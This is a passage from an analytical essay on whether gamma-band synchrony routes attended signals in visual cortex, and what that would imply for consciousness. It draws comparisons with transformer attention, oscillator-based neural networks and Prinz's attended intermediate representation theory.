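Coherence rises in all three cases, but the connection changes only in the last. Dowdall and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, explained power, which is coherence multiplied by the receiver's total power at that frequency. In this model it equals w²S, the power that reaches the receiver. Dividing it by the sender's power gives w², which shows whether the connection has changed. The method needs clean recordings and is hard to interpret when signals travel in both directions, as they do between V1 and V4.

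Dowdall and colleagues simulated two senders competing for one receiver to see whether frequency alone could reproduce Bosman's result. The senders had equally strong rhythms at 62 and 66 Hz, and the receiver's own rhythm was at 60 Hz. The 66 Hz sender was more coherent with the receiver, although both senders were connected to it equally strongly. The difference grew when the researchers added signals running back from the receiver, and they regard it as an artefact of how coherence works.

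The simulation gave this result only when the receiver was an integrator, which passes on a wide range of frequencies and weakens only the fastest. The other kind of receiver, a resonator, amplifies input near its own preferred frequency. With a resonator tuned to 60 Hz, the result reversed and the 66 Hz sender became less coherent. Dowdall and colleagues conclude that V4 behaves more like an integrator. This may still be compatible with the cortical resonance at 30–90 Hz that supporters of CTC emphasise, because a resonance that broad might respond almost equally to 62 and 66 Hz.

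The model is about measurement, and Dowdall and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain why attention changes the frequency or how the change affects communication. A higher frequency might still help the attended signal, but the benefit could also come from the higher firing rates that attention usually produces in V1.

Supporters of CTC have a good reply to the point about firing rates. According to Lisitsyn and colleagues, attention changes firing only slightly in the V1 and V2 neurons that send signals to V4. Yet V4 neurons with two stimuli in their receptive field respond almost as if only the attended one were there. Source mixing with a fixed w doesn't explain how such a small difference at the input becomes a large difference at the output.

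Models based on resonance offer an alternative to CTC. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* presents one that relies on normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours, so a modest advantage for one stimulus can suppress the response to another. In this model, normalisation produces a resonance that determines both the frequencies at which V1 and V2 are coherent and those at which V1 activity best predicts V2 activity. Coherence and effective communication therefore occur together because they have the same cause. *Communication through Resonance in Spiking Neuronal Networks* (Hahn, Bujan and colleagues, 2014) had already described a similar model, in which rhythmic activity amplifies weak signals through resonance and coherence between areas appears as the signals spread, without a separate mechanism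 to create it.

New evidence on frequency is compatible with either answer. A 2026 conference abstract, *Attention-driven gamma-frequency modulations in V1 predict V1–V4 inter-areal synchrony in the macaque's visual cortex*, suggests that a small increase in the sender's frequency might help it synchronise with the receiver. But Dowdall's model also predicts that coherence increases when the sender's frequency rises, without improving transmission.

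### Whether the filter could work with real signals

Ray and Maunsell had already objected in 2010 that gamma's frequency is too variable for CTC. They found that gamma's frequency in monkey V1 rose with contrast and followed changes in contrast within a fraction of a second. When contrast varied across a large stimulus, V1 sites only 400 micrometres apart had gamma at different frequencies. Rhythms at 40 and 50 Hz, for example, go from in phase to opposite phase in 50 milliseconds, so neurons responding to one object couldn't keep a fixed phase relation for long.

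This is a bigger problem for the older binding idea than for CTC, which needs synchrony only between a sending group and its receiver. Rhythms with different average frequencies can also synchronise briefly, because their frequencies vary from moment to moment and sometimes match. Recordings from V1 show that these periods recur and that the two sites return to a preferred phase relation each time.

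Contrast is still a problem for the 2015 version of CTC, in which a higher frequency gives the attended stimulus its advantage. People can attend to a faint patch beside a high-contrast one. The high-contrast patch should produce faster gamma, and the difference can be larger than the 2–3 Hz associated with attention in Bosman's experiment. If V4 always synchronized to the faster rhythm, people would find it very hard to attend to the faint patch. Either attention can shift the frequency by much more than 2–3 Hz in such cases, or something other than frequency determines which patch's signal V4 favors.

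Thomas Akam and Dimitri Kullmann raised a different objection in 2012, using a mathematical model of a receiver with rhythmic gain. The receiver could accurately recover the signal from one group of neurons while others sent distracting signals, but only under certain conditions. The wanted signal had to be strongly rhythmic, because otherwise the random variation in individual neurons' spikes outweighed the benefit. It also had to differ from the distractors in the amplitude, phase or frequency of its rhythm. Accuracy was worst when a distractor had a rhythm in the same frequency band and no fixed phase relation to the receiver.

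The formula in the previous section shows why. With the values used there, a distractor's contribution varies between 0.68 and 1.32 as its phase drifts. The receiver cannot distinguish this variation from real changes in the stimulus, so the drifting phase adds noise as well as letting the distractor through.

Bosman's recordings look like this worst case. The gamma frequencies of the relevant and irrelevant V1 sites overlapped substantially, and the irrelevant site was only weakly synchronised with V4. The best defence of CTC is that a receiver with a short sensitive period in each cycle is much more selective than one with smooth rhythms. Researchers have to measure how short this period is in a working brain.

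### Driving the rhythm with light

Researchers can test whether gamma changes transmission by creating the rhythm themselves and measuring how the neurons respond to an input. They can do this with optogenetics, making chosen neurons sensitive to light and controlling their activity with flashes.

In 2009, Cardin and colleagues produced gamma in mice by flashing light at inhibitory neurons. They moved a whisker at different points in the light-driven cycle and recorded from the part of the cortex that responds to whiskers. According to *Hypotheses relating to the function of the claustrum*, the timing of the sensory input within the gamma cycle determined both the size and the precision of the response.

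In 2016, Ni and colleagues shone a constant light on a visual area in anaesthetised cats, and the neurons there generated their own gamma rhythm. The strength of their response to an input again depended on the phase at which it arrived. The rhythm didn't spread back to the earlier area that supplied the input, so gamma in the receiving area alone seems to have been enough to change the response. They also found that natural gamma in V4 of awake monkeys affected responses to sudden changes in a stimulus. The monkeys reacted fastest when the change arrived at the phases that gave the strongest responses.

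In *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, Lewis and colleagues drove excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of cats with randomly fluctuating light, which contains many frequencies at once. The neurons' spikes followed the light's gamma-frequency components best. Because the researchers chose the input, the direction of cause and effect is clear, unlike in recordings of natural coherence.

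All three experiments show that gamma can change how neurons respond to input, but none shows that attention uses this effect. The animals in the light experiments were not choosing between stimuli, and there was no second input to exclude. Light can also produce a stronger or more regular rhythm than the cortex normally has. The benefit of good timing depends heavily on how deep the rhythm is, so an effect that is large under a flashing light may be small during ordinary vision. Ni's results with natural gamma in monkeys are important for that reason, but the researchers observed the rhythm without controlling its phase.

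### Single pulses during an attention task

In *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal*, Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025) came closer to testing CTC in animals that were paying attention. Two monkeys watched shapes that gradually changed into other shapes, and released a lever when the cued shape returned to its original form. Two of the shapes were inside the receptive fields of the same V4 neurons, so they competed to drive those neurons. One of the two was also inside the smaller receptive fields of V2 neurons near an electrode.

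On two-thirds of the trials, the researchers sent one weak electrical pulse through this electrode at a random moment in each cycle of shape changes. Each pulse made some V2 neurons fire together, and their spikes reached V4 about 9 milliseconds later. The extra spikes carried no information about the shapes, so Drebitz and colleagues expected them to interfere with the task. If gamma controls when V4 can receive incoming signals, the interference should depend on where V4 was in its gamma cycle.

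The pulses did interfere. The median share of trials on which a monkey failed to respond rose from 6.7% to 11.0% in one animal and from 4.3% to 6.9% in the other. In the analysis of phase, the results were:

| | Spikes arrive in the most disruptive quarter of the cycle | Spikes arrive in the least disruptive quarter | No pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets missed (both monkeys) | 31.9% | 15% | 12.5% |
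| Delay in reaction time, monkey B | 45 ms | 0 ms | – |
| Delay in reaction time, monkey T | 70 ms | 21 ms (not significant) | – |

The most disruptive quarter of the cycle was near the peak of excitability. V4 neurons also fired a clear burst of extra spikes only when the pulse's effect arrived during a similar part of the cycle. Even then, reactions were slower only on trials when V4 fired more than usual. This links the slower reactions to V4's response, and the researchers found no change in eye position that could explain the slowing.

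Because the pulses came at random moments, nothing else about a trial could have determined the phase at which they arrived, which is an advantage over the studies that relate natural phase differences to reaction times. The result is strong evidence that the effect of a signal from V2 on V4 depends on gamma phase, so a model with a fixed w is wrong for this connection.

The pulses were about as disruptive when the V2 electrode was at the site for the ignored shape as when it was at the site for the attended one. If attention simply weakened the connections from neurons representing the ignored shape, pulses there should have been less disruptive. The result is consistent with CTC, because an artificial volley can arrive at a good phase even if the ignored shape's own volleys don't. But the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the connections were equally strong.

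The percentages probably overstate the effect in general. Drebitz and colleagues analysed phase only in sessions in which the pulses had increased the number of misses, which excluded 14 of 40 sessions for one monkey. They also centred the two quarters of the cycle on the highest and lowest points of each curve, which would produce some difference even in random data. The observed difference was larger than this produced in shuffled data (p = 0.0021), so the dependence on phase looks real even if its size is uncertain.

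The word "synchronization" in the paper's title slightly overstates what the experiment tested. Drebitz and colleagues varied when extra spikes arrived, but they didn't change the synchrony between V2 and V4, and they found no substantial effect of the pulses on V4's gamma rhythm. V4 has the sensitive periods that CTC requires, but the experiment can't show that attention works by making the attended signal arrive during them.

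### Which neurons follow the rhythm

Another set of recordings gives reason to doubt that coherence directs the signal flow. Spyropoulos, Schneider and colleagues recorded from 311 single neurons in V1 and 397 in V4, along with the field potentials in both areas (*Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects*). The field potentials synchronised in the gamma band. Among neurons whose firing followed V1's gamma, those in V4 fired about a quarter of a cycle later than those in V1. At 60 Hz that would be about 4 milliseconds, a plausible time for signals to travel from V1 to V4.

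According to Dowdall and colleagues, V1's gamma did not drive V4's excitatory neurons, which carry V4's signals to other areas, whether or not the monkey was attending to the stimulus. This finding is awkward for CTC. Bosman and colleagues couldn't have detected it because they recorded only field potentials. If it is general, V1 and V4 can show gamma coherence even though the V4 neurons that would pass the signal on are not following V1's rhythm, which is what one would expect from source mixing.

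It doesn't strictly contradict the pulse experiment. Drebitz and colleagues stimulated V2 instead of V1, and an electrical pulse makes neurons fire more nearly together than they usually do. V4 might respond to such a volley but not follow the weaker volleys that arrive from V1 in normal vision. V4's sensitivity could also vary with its own gamma cycle even if that cycle had no stable relation to V1's. Attention would then need some other way to favour one input, and gamma phase would make transmission more variable without directing it.

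*Attentional selection and communication through coherence* calls the support for CTC circumstantial. It also reports a rival view that CTC has the causal order backwards and should be called "coherence through communication". The 2025 experiment provides considerably better than circumstantial evidence for one part of the mechanism. Researchers still don't agree on the mechanism as a whole, and Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain*, attribute this partly to a lack of tests across the whole brain.

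For step 2 of the argument, the evidence supports the claim that gamma phase can change how well a signal gets through, but not yet that gamma plays this role in attention. A direct test would shift the timing of gamma in one group of V1 neurons relative to V4, without changing their firing rate, while a monkey attends to the stimulus they represent. If CTC is right, V4 should carry less information about that stimulus and the monkey should miss changes in it. If coherence is only a by-product, the measured phase relation should change without affecting the monkey's performance.

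## Artificial attention: routing without a rhythm

Step 3 of the argument is that routing doesn't need a rhythm, and the usual example is the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of neural network for translating between languages. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words in parallel, and one word can affect how the network represents another only through the attention operation.

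### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by three matrices, whose entries it learned in training, to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a word's query with the keys of all the words to decide how much of each word's value to pass on to it. For all the words at once, the calculation is

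Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Softmax then turns the scaled scores s₁, s₂, … for each query into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of input i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

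Suppose a word can receive information from two sources, A and B, and d is 4. A's key is (2, 0, 0, 0) and B's is (0, 2, 0, 0). If the receiving word's query is (2, 0, 0, 0), the dot products are 4 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives scaled scores of 2 and 0. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, A's weight is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and B's is 0.12. The output is 0.88 times A's value plus 0.12 times B's. Doubling the query to (4, 0, 0, 0) gives scaled scores of 4 and 0, and weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

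If the query is (0, 2, 0, 0) instead, the weights swap, and the receiving word gets mostly B's value. The keys, values and learned matrices are the same as before, but a different source now dominates the output. In this sense, attention routes signals. V4 has a similar problem when two patches compete for the same neurons.

Researchers disagree about whether coherence affects the signal at all. Attention weights do affect the signal, because the network multiplies the values by them. A high weight still doesn't show that a source mattered much to the network's final answer, since the value it multiplies may be close to zero.

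Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too extreme. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in the original transformer, unscaled scores would typically be around 8 above or below zero. Between two sources, a difference of 8 gives the higher-scoring one 99.97% of the weight. Small changes to the matrices then have almost no effect on the output, which makes learning slow.

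The original transformer ran eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each attention layer. Each head has its own matrices, so a word can draw information from different words for different purposes. Vaswani and colleagues found that many heads seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so in the original transformer Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's vector to mark its position. These waves vary with position in the sentence, not with time, so they aren't a rhythm. A version that learned its own position markers performed almost identically.

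### Transformer attention compared with communication through coherence

| | Transformer attention | Communication through coherence (CTC) |
|---|---|---|
| What selects a signal | The match between a query and a key | The fit between the sender's rhythm and the receiver's |
| How a competitor loses | Softmax gives it a smaller share of the output | Its volleys arrive while the receiver is inhibited |
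| What sets the route | Content, including position | Timing |
| Capacity | No fixed number of inputs, but the weights must add up to 1 | One sender at a time, if it captures the receiver |
| Selection over time | One calculation per layer | Builds up over several gamma cycles |
| Feedback from later stages | None within a single pass through the layers | Slower rhythms from higher areas control gamma |

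Artificial attention routes by content and communication through coherence (CTC) routes by timing, partly because the two mechanisms do different jobs. Artificial attention compares queries with keys to work out which inputs are relevant, then multiplies the values by the resulting weights to deliver them. CTC covers only the delivery, so it should be compared with the multiplication by weights, not the whole attention operation.

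Softmax also easily solves a problem that CTC was meant to solve, which is how a slight difference in firing at the input to V4 becomes a large difference in V4's response. In a transformer, softmax exponentiates the scores, so each extra point of difference between two scores multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 2.7.

A brain could do something similar without gamma. Softmax divides each input's exponential by the sum of all the inputs' exponentials, which makes it a form of normalisation. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, reports that spatial and feature attention are thought to act on the circuits that perform normalisation in the visual cortex. Normalisation is therefore a closer biological counterpart to softmax than gamma is.

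Capacity is harder to compare. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) contrasts transformers, which can process every part of the input at once if they have enough computing power, with people, who miss things in plain sight. In a famous experiment, half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. But a transformer's attention is also limited, because its weights share a fixed total. If one word scores 4 and a thousand others score 0, the first word gets only 54.6/1,054.6 of the weight, or about 5%. Computing power is another limit, since the model compares every word's query with every word's key. A text of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 words needs four million.

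Transformers have some selection over time and some feedback, but not within a layer. A transformer writing a translation produces one word, adds it to its input and computes new attention weights for the next. In the original design, the part that writes the translation also sends queries to the part that has read the source sentence, so the translation so far helps determine which source words it uses. This resembles top-down attention, but it doesn't change how the network represents the source sentence. In the visual system, by contrast, beta feedback strengthens the gamma influence coming up from lower areas.

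### How misleading the shared name is

Lindsay defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". On this definition, the attention in earlier translation networks was closer to biological attention than the transformer's is. Those networks produced a translation one word at a time, and their current state at each step determined which parts of the source sentence they drew on. Self-attention, which relates the words of one text to each other, has no obvious top-down part. Lindsay thinks its closest counterpart in psychology may be priming, in which one stimulus changes how a person processes the next. For example, people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital", without selecting one word and ignoring the other.

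The analogy works better for some networks that process images. One network from 2014 processed only a small patch of an image at a time and learned which patch to process next, much as people move their eyes. Other networks multiply activity by a number that is larger for some image locations than for others, which is similar to how attention changes neurons' activity when the eyes stay still.

A transformer learns matrices in training and uses them to compute new attention weights for every input. Zhao and colleagues add that people direct their attention according to goals, whereas transformers learn their attention weights from data, which is not quite right about transformers. An instruction in a language model's input can change the weights, so it can play part of the role that a goal plays in human attention. But the transformer has no separate system that keeps the goal in place while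 the rest of the input changes.

Neuroscience also has no settled meaning of "attention" for the transformer to match. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes it as a mechanism for selecting a meaningful subset of incoming stimuli, but notes that the word covers phenomena at many scales and in many senses. Softmax doesn't strictly select a subset, since every input keeps some weight unless the designers block it.

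Step 3 requires only a system in which the same inputs can have different effects depending on what is relevant, and transformers clearly qualify. They need not have the goals or limits of human attention, and the shared name "attention" is misleading if it suggests that they do.

Lindsay points out that many effects of attention in the brain, including greater synchrony, make sense mainly as ways to strengthen the signal from noisy, spiking neurons. The units in most artificial networks pass exact numbers and have no spikes to synchronise. The success of transformers may therefore show only that a system without noisy spikes doesn't need synchrony to compensate for them.

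### Oscillators that group features

Some artificial networks do use rhythms, or at least phases. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced the usual units of a network with units based on the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators synchronise. In the original model, the phase θᵢ of each oscillator changes at the rate

ωᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

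where ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural frequency and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive connection pulls two phases together and a negative one pushes them towards opposite phases. Two oscillators that pull on each other equally, with strength J, will lock together if their natural frequencies differ by no more than 2J.

In the new network, known as AKOrN, each unit is a vector of length 1 that rotates, usually in four dimensions. At every step, the other units and the image pull it in new directions, and the network then resets its length to 1. After several steps, the network computes weighted sums of the vectors and measures their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way add up to a length of 2, while two opposite vectors cancel out. Aligned units therefore have more effect on the next stage. This effect resembles both the old binding idea and CTC.

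The version of AKOrN that did best at finding objects still uses ordinary transformer attention for routing. Queries, keys and softmax determine how strongly the units affect each other, and the units' alignment groups features.

These are some of the results:

| Test | AKOrN | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in artificial scenes (0 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 80.5 | 66.2 with an ordinary update rule |
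| Sudoku puzzles like those in training | 100% solved | 59.8% with an ordinary update rule |
| Harder Sudoku puzzles, with extra steps | 52% solved | 34% for repeated self-attention |
| Small photographs altered to fool the network | 58.9% correct | 0% for a standard image network |

On the harder puzzles, Miyato and colleagues raised the score from 52% to 89.5% by running the network from 4,096 random starting states and keeping the answer with the lowest "energy", a measure of how well the oscillators have settled. The best earlier method they list solved 62.1%. The gap between 52% and the comparison network's 34% is a fairer measure of what the oscillators added, because neither score used this selection. AKOrN's resistance to altered photographs came with lower accuracy on unaltered ones, 88.9% compared with the standard network's 94.4%.

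It is doubtful that a rhythm produced these gains. For the comparisons with an ordinary update rule, Miyato and colleagues removed the operations that keep each vector at length 1 but kept the natural frequencies that make the vectors rotate. The comparisons therefore show that constraining the length helps, but not whether the rotation does.

Two-dimensional units are the closest to real phase oscillators, because a single angle describes each one, but they did badly on both main tasks. Their score for finding objects fell to 44.6, and they solved 0.3% of the ordinary Sudoku puzzles. They did help the network resist altered photographs. Still, AKOrN worked mostly because its units were less like a brain rhythm than its name suggests.

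A later paper, *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026), describes AKOrN as strong on Sudoku and mazes. It also reports that the original form was hard to train on a set of extremely difficult Sudoku puzzles, so it uses a modified version.

### Letters that take turns

In *Oscillations in an artificial neural network convert competing inputs*, Duecker, Idiart and colleagues (2024) added a true rhythm to a network, but it was a 10 Hz alpha rhythm rather than gamma. Their co-author Ole Jensen had earlier proposed, with Mazaheri, that alpha gates signals by inhibition.

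The researchers first trained a small network to recognise the letters A, E and T, shown one at a time. When they showed it two letters together, it gave a mixture of the two answers. Without further training, they then added a form of fatigue, which made a recently active unit harder to activate for about a tenth of a second, and a wave of inhibition that reached every unit ten times a second. To imitate attention, they made one letter brighter than the other.

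With fatigue alone, the network alternated between the two letters, but unsteadily, and it sometimes output the letter that wasn't there. The 10 Hz inhibition made the alternation regular. As the inhibition weakened in each cycle, the units for the brighter letter became active first, then fatigued, and the units for the other letter became active. The network could not do this reliably with three letters.

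The rhythm here let both letters through in turn, whereas CTC is supposed to keep one out. It made the order of the letters stable, but the researchers had already set which letter came first by changing the brightness.

Duecker and colleagues also tested an idea from CTC by shifting the rhythm in one layer relative to the next. If phase controlled communication between the layers, opposite phases should have blocked it. The network still identified both letters at almost every shift. This is weak evidence against CTC, because the rhythm was much slower than gamma and the network was tiny. But it does show that giving two connected layers a rhythm isn't enough to make their relative phase important.

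### Simulated and physical rhythms

The 10 Hz rhythm in that network existed only in the calculation. The computer calculated the state of every unit in steps of one millisecond of simulated time, so 100 steps made up one cycle. The letters would have appeared in the same order whether each step took the computer a microsecond or a day, so nothing in the machine had to rise and fall ten times a second. The processor's clock is a physical rhythm, but it runs at billions of cycles a second and is unrelated to the simulated one.

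Timing in the cortex depends on physical processes that can't be paused. Inhibition wears off at its own pace, and a volley of spikes that arrives too late has less effect.

*Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) replaces a transformer's attention with a formula derived from synchronisation, so the network doesn't have to simulate oscillators over time. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) assigns a phase to each word in a language model and uses attention to pull each phase towards a weighted average of the others. For fixed attention weights, this is exactly one step of the Kuramoto model. The mathematics of attention and synchronisation can therefore overlap a good deal, even when nothing in the computer oscillates.

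*Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Pasqualetti and Guo, 2026) shows how a physical device and a formula could reach the same result. Each word has an oscillator, and several fixed reference phases, called anchors, pull on it with different strengths. The oscillator settles at a compromise phase, and its distance from each anchor determines the attention weights. If two anchors are 90 degrees apart and pull with strengths of 3 and 1, the oscillator settles 18 degrees from the stronger one, and the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. If the anchors are in opposite phases, the stronger one gets all the weight. As in CTC, how strongly a competing signal is suppressed depends on the phases.

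An array of electrical oscillators could settle into this compromise, while a computer can calculate it with a short formula. Pasqualetti and Guo use the formula to train the network and intend the physical array to run it once trained. They proved that both give the same weights, apart from rare starting points and any error from stopping the array too early. Their method matched softmax at recognising spoken keywords but did worse at predicting text, although the gap narrowed as they gave the oscillators more dimensions.

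They see little reason to use oscillators in ordinary software, where softmax is simpler and faster. A physical version would use less energy. It would also be somewhat resistant to errors, because the array tends to return to the right state after a disturbance. Whether a rhythm is useful can thus depend on the hardware.

### How much step 3 establishes

Step 3 is true as stated. Transformers route signals selectively without gamma or any other rhythm, so selective routing in general doesn't require one. This rules out any argument that the brain must use gamma because nothing else could route signals selectively.

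The fact that transformers can route information without a rhythm doesn't show that the brain can do without gamma. Transformers rely on things that brains lack, including exact numbers, a direct comparison between every pair of inputs, and results that don't depend on when a signal arrives. Gamma might be useful in the brain because neurons are noisy, their connections are mostly fixed over a fraction of a second, and their signals take several milliseconds to travel between areas.

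A better test of whether the brain needs gamma for routing is whether neurons could route signals without it. The obvious alternative is changes in firing rate combined with normalisation, and models of both exist. If they can account for how V4 favours the attended stimulus, then gamma is unnecessary for routing even in a brain. The success of transformers makes that possibility easier to take seriously, but experiments on neurons are still needed.

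The differences between the two kinds of routing also limit how far step 3 can support a conclusion about consciousness. Routing in the visual cortex takes time, involves feedback from higher areas and depends on physical timing, while a transformer layer routes information in a single calculation with none of these features. Someone who thinks routing matters for awareness could have any of them in mind, so an example of routing that lacks them all wouldn't count against that view.

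## What a routing role implies for gamma's link to consciousness

Step 4 of the argument concludes that gamma has no special link to consciousness. Suppose gamma routes signals in the brain, as communication through coherence (CTC) proposes, and transformers show that routing can work without a rhythm. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as a special link.

### Four kinds of link

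Gamma could be part of what consciousness is, as molecular motion is part of what heat is. It could be necessary for consciousness without being part of it, as a human brain's blood supply is. It could be a reliable sign of consciousness, so that researchers could tell from gamma whether a person had seen something. Or it could merely accompany consciousness in human brains, which Godfrey-Smith (2026) compares in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* to the hum of an old computer as it works.

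If gamma is part of consciousness, it is also necessary, because nothing could be conscious without it. If it isn't part of consciousness, it could still be necessary but a poor sign of consciousness, like blood flow to the brain, which continues during dreamless sleep. It could also be a reliable sign without being necessary, just as snoring shows that someone is asleep even though many people sleep silently. Or it could be necessary only for some kinds of systems, as lungs are for people but not for most fish.

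Strictly, step 4 is the claim that gamma is not part of the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), which concerns brains, not machines. Belonging to the NCC is also a little weaker than being necessary for an experience, because a brain might have two sets of activity, one with gamma and one without, that are each just enough for the same experience.

Gamma can be a sign of seeing even if step 4 is right. In the earlier example, people see 60% of attended gratings and 40% of unattended ones. If gamma is high exactly when they attend, guessing "seen" when gamma is high and "missed" when it is low would be right 60% of the time. If people saw 95% of attended stimuli and 20% of unattended ones, the guesses would be right 87.5% of the time, even though gamma would still contribute nothing to seeing.

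The steps of the argument put different links at risk:

| Step | Part of consciousness | Necessary condition | Reliable sign | Accompaniment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gamma follows attention | At risk only if people see things without gamma | At risk only if people see things without gamma | At risk if gamma also occurs for things people miss | Explained, if people mostly see what they attend to |
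| 2. Gamma routes signals | At risk if consciousness is something other than routing | Not at risk | Not at risk | Explained |
| 3. Routing works without a rhythm | At risk if gamma does nothing but route | At risk for machines on the same condition, but not for brains | Useless for machines | Not at risk |

People in Pitts and colleagues' experiment saw the irrelevant squares but showed no measurable gamma at 30–40 Hz. This counts against the first two links, though only for that kind of gamma. Wyart and Tallon-Baudry's high-frequency gamma rose for attended gratings whether or not people saw them, so it is a poor sign of seeing. The argument doesn't affect the last link, which hardly anyone disputes.

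### One mechanism can serve two functions

Evidence that gamma serves attention does not by itself show that gamma plays no role in consciousness. Spikes also serve attention, but that doesn't mean they have nothing to do with consciousness.

Tallon-Baudry makes this comparison. She treats synchrony as a code that populations of neurons can use for any purpose, much as single neurons use spikes. Besides attention and awareness, researchers have linked gamma synchrony to the binding of features, memory and learning. In one experiment she cites, stimuli close to the pain threshold produced gamma in the part of the cortex that handles touch, and its strength closely followed people's ratings of the pain. (Pain also attracts attention, so this result has the usual ambiguity.)

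On this view the inference fails, but gamma as a whole still isn't specific to consciousness. The brain uses it for many purposes, so it can't be a good sign of any one of them. Particular gamma activity could still belong to the neural correlates of consciousness, just as particular spikes could. The obvious candidate is the mid-frequency band that, in the 2008 experiment, tracked whether participants saw the stimulus.

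The inference might be repaired with a further premise about causes. There are two ways in which attention could affect both gamma and seeing:

- Attention changes gamma, and separately makes stimuli easier to see, for instance by raising firing rates. Gamma then plays no part in seeing.
- Attention changes gamma, gamma gets the signal through to later areas, and people see the stimulus because the signal arrived.

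Gamma serves attention in both cases, so evidence that it does can't tell us which is true. If CTC is correct, the second case is more likely. Step 2 therefore makes it harder to say that gamma has nothing to do with seeing, at least in human brains.

Shifting gamma's timing during attention, the direct test of CTC, would also help separate these two cases. If gamma gets the signal through, people should see the stimulus less often when the timing is wrong. Drebitz and colleagues' experiment on monkeys came fairly close to this test, but a monkey that fails to respond may still have seen the target.

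Even if gamma helps cause seeing, it may not be part of seeing. The lens of the eye also affects what reaches the brain, and people with a clouded lens see less, but no one thinks the lens is where consciousness occurs. Anyone who claims that gamma is part of conscious seeing has to explain why sending a signal to the right place, or sending it rhythmically, should make it conscious.

### Prinz's theory: consciousness as attended representation

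The philosopher Jesse Prinz has an explanation that reverses the argument. In a review of Prinz's 2012 book *The Conscious Brain*, Christopher Mole describes a theory in two parts, one about which representations can become conscious and one about what makes them conscious.

The brain represents a scene at several levels. Early stages of vision represent isolated edges and small differences between the two eyes' images. Late stages represent objects regardless of viewpoint, so a chair is represented the same way from the front and the side. Intermediate stages represent surfaces and shapes at particular angles and distances from the viewer. Prinz argues that this intermediate level matches what people experience. We see a chair from where we are standing, not as a collection of edges or as an object seen from no particular angle.

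Many intermediate representations remain unconscious. According to Prinz, one becomes conscious when it becomes available to working memory, and he uses "attention" to mean the process that makes it available. He calls this theory the attended intermediate representation theory, or AIR.

In Prinz's theory, brains do this through gamma oscillations. He uses the term "vectorwave" for the combined activity of a population of neurons that represents something and fires in step. On his account, consciousness arises when vectorwaves that realise intermediate representations fire in the gamma range and so become available to working memory. Closer To Truth's *Prinz's Neurofunctionalism* quotes a passage in which he links synchrony directly to routing, writing that attention "changes the flow of information" and that the change "depends on synchronized neural firing". He also associates synchrony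 with the unity of consciousness and with how long an experience lasts.

Prinz can therefore accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 4. If consciousness consists in attention making certain representations available, and gamma is how the brain does this, then we should expect gamma to follow attention. Crick and Koch proposed a similar route from attention through gamma to working memory in 1990, though Prinz requires only that a representation be available to working memory, so a person needn't store everything they see.

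As with Crick and Koch's theory, the finding fits the attention-only view equally well, so evidence for step 1 can't by itself count against Prinz. Evidence against him could come from cases in which people attend to something, with or without gamma, but don't see it.

### Attention to things people do not see

Prinz holds that attention is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so attention without awareness would contradict his view. Koch and Tsuchiya (2007) argued that people can attend to things without consciously perceiving them. According to Mole, the clearest case at the time seemed to be GY, the man with blindsight whose responses improved with cues in his blind field. Mole prefers theories in which attention is essentially related to agency and usually, but not necessarily, accompanies consciousness.

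Part of Prinz's reply is that GY may have a general problem representing objects. GY's brain might not form intermediate representations of things in his blind field, in which case there would be nothing suitable for attention to make conscious.

Mole objects that this reply depends on how one reads the theory. On a modest reading, consciousness is availability to working memory, and only intermediate representations happen to become available. GY's lack of intermediate representations then couldn't explain why he attends without being conscious. On an ambitious reading, being at the intermediate level is part of what makes a representation conscious. The reply works on this reading, but Mole thinks it is the wrong one. A 24-year-old man with schizophrenia described seeing things flat, in hundreds of pieces that he had to put together like a jigsaw puzzle. This sounds like conscious experience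 of something too fragmentary to count as intermediate.

The reply about GY also doesn't apply to people with undamaged brains. Kentridge and colleagues found that attention changed the effect of masked coloured discs that healthy people couldn't see. Prinz could say that the discs never reached the intermediate level, or that attention in his sense never acted on them, but he would need evidence for either claim beyond the fact that people didn't see the discs.

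In a harder case, from David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto, people couldn't see a masked stimulus but could use its orientation to guess whether a second, visible stimulus was tilted relative to it. Soto and his colleagues concluded that the unseen stimulus was in working memory. Prinz answers that it was in a different store, called fragile visual short-term memory. Independent evidence supports such a store, since some interventions disrupt it without disrupting working memory, and others do the reverse.

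As Mole notes, Prinz accepts that these guesses were deliberate judgements and that the unseen stimulus influenced them. So he can't define working memory as whatever store guides deliberate judgement. He defines it as a particular brain system, identified by its neurons as well as its function.

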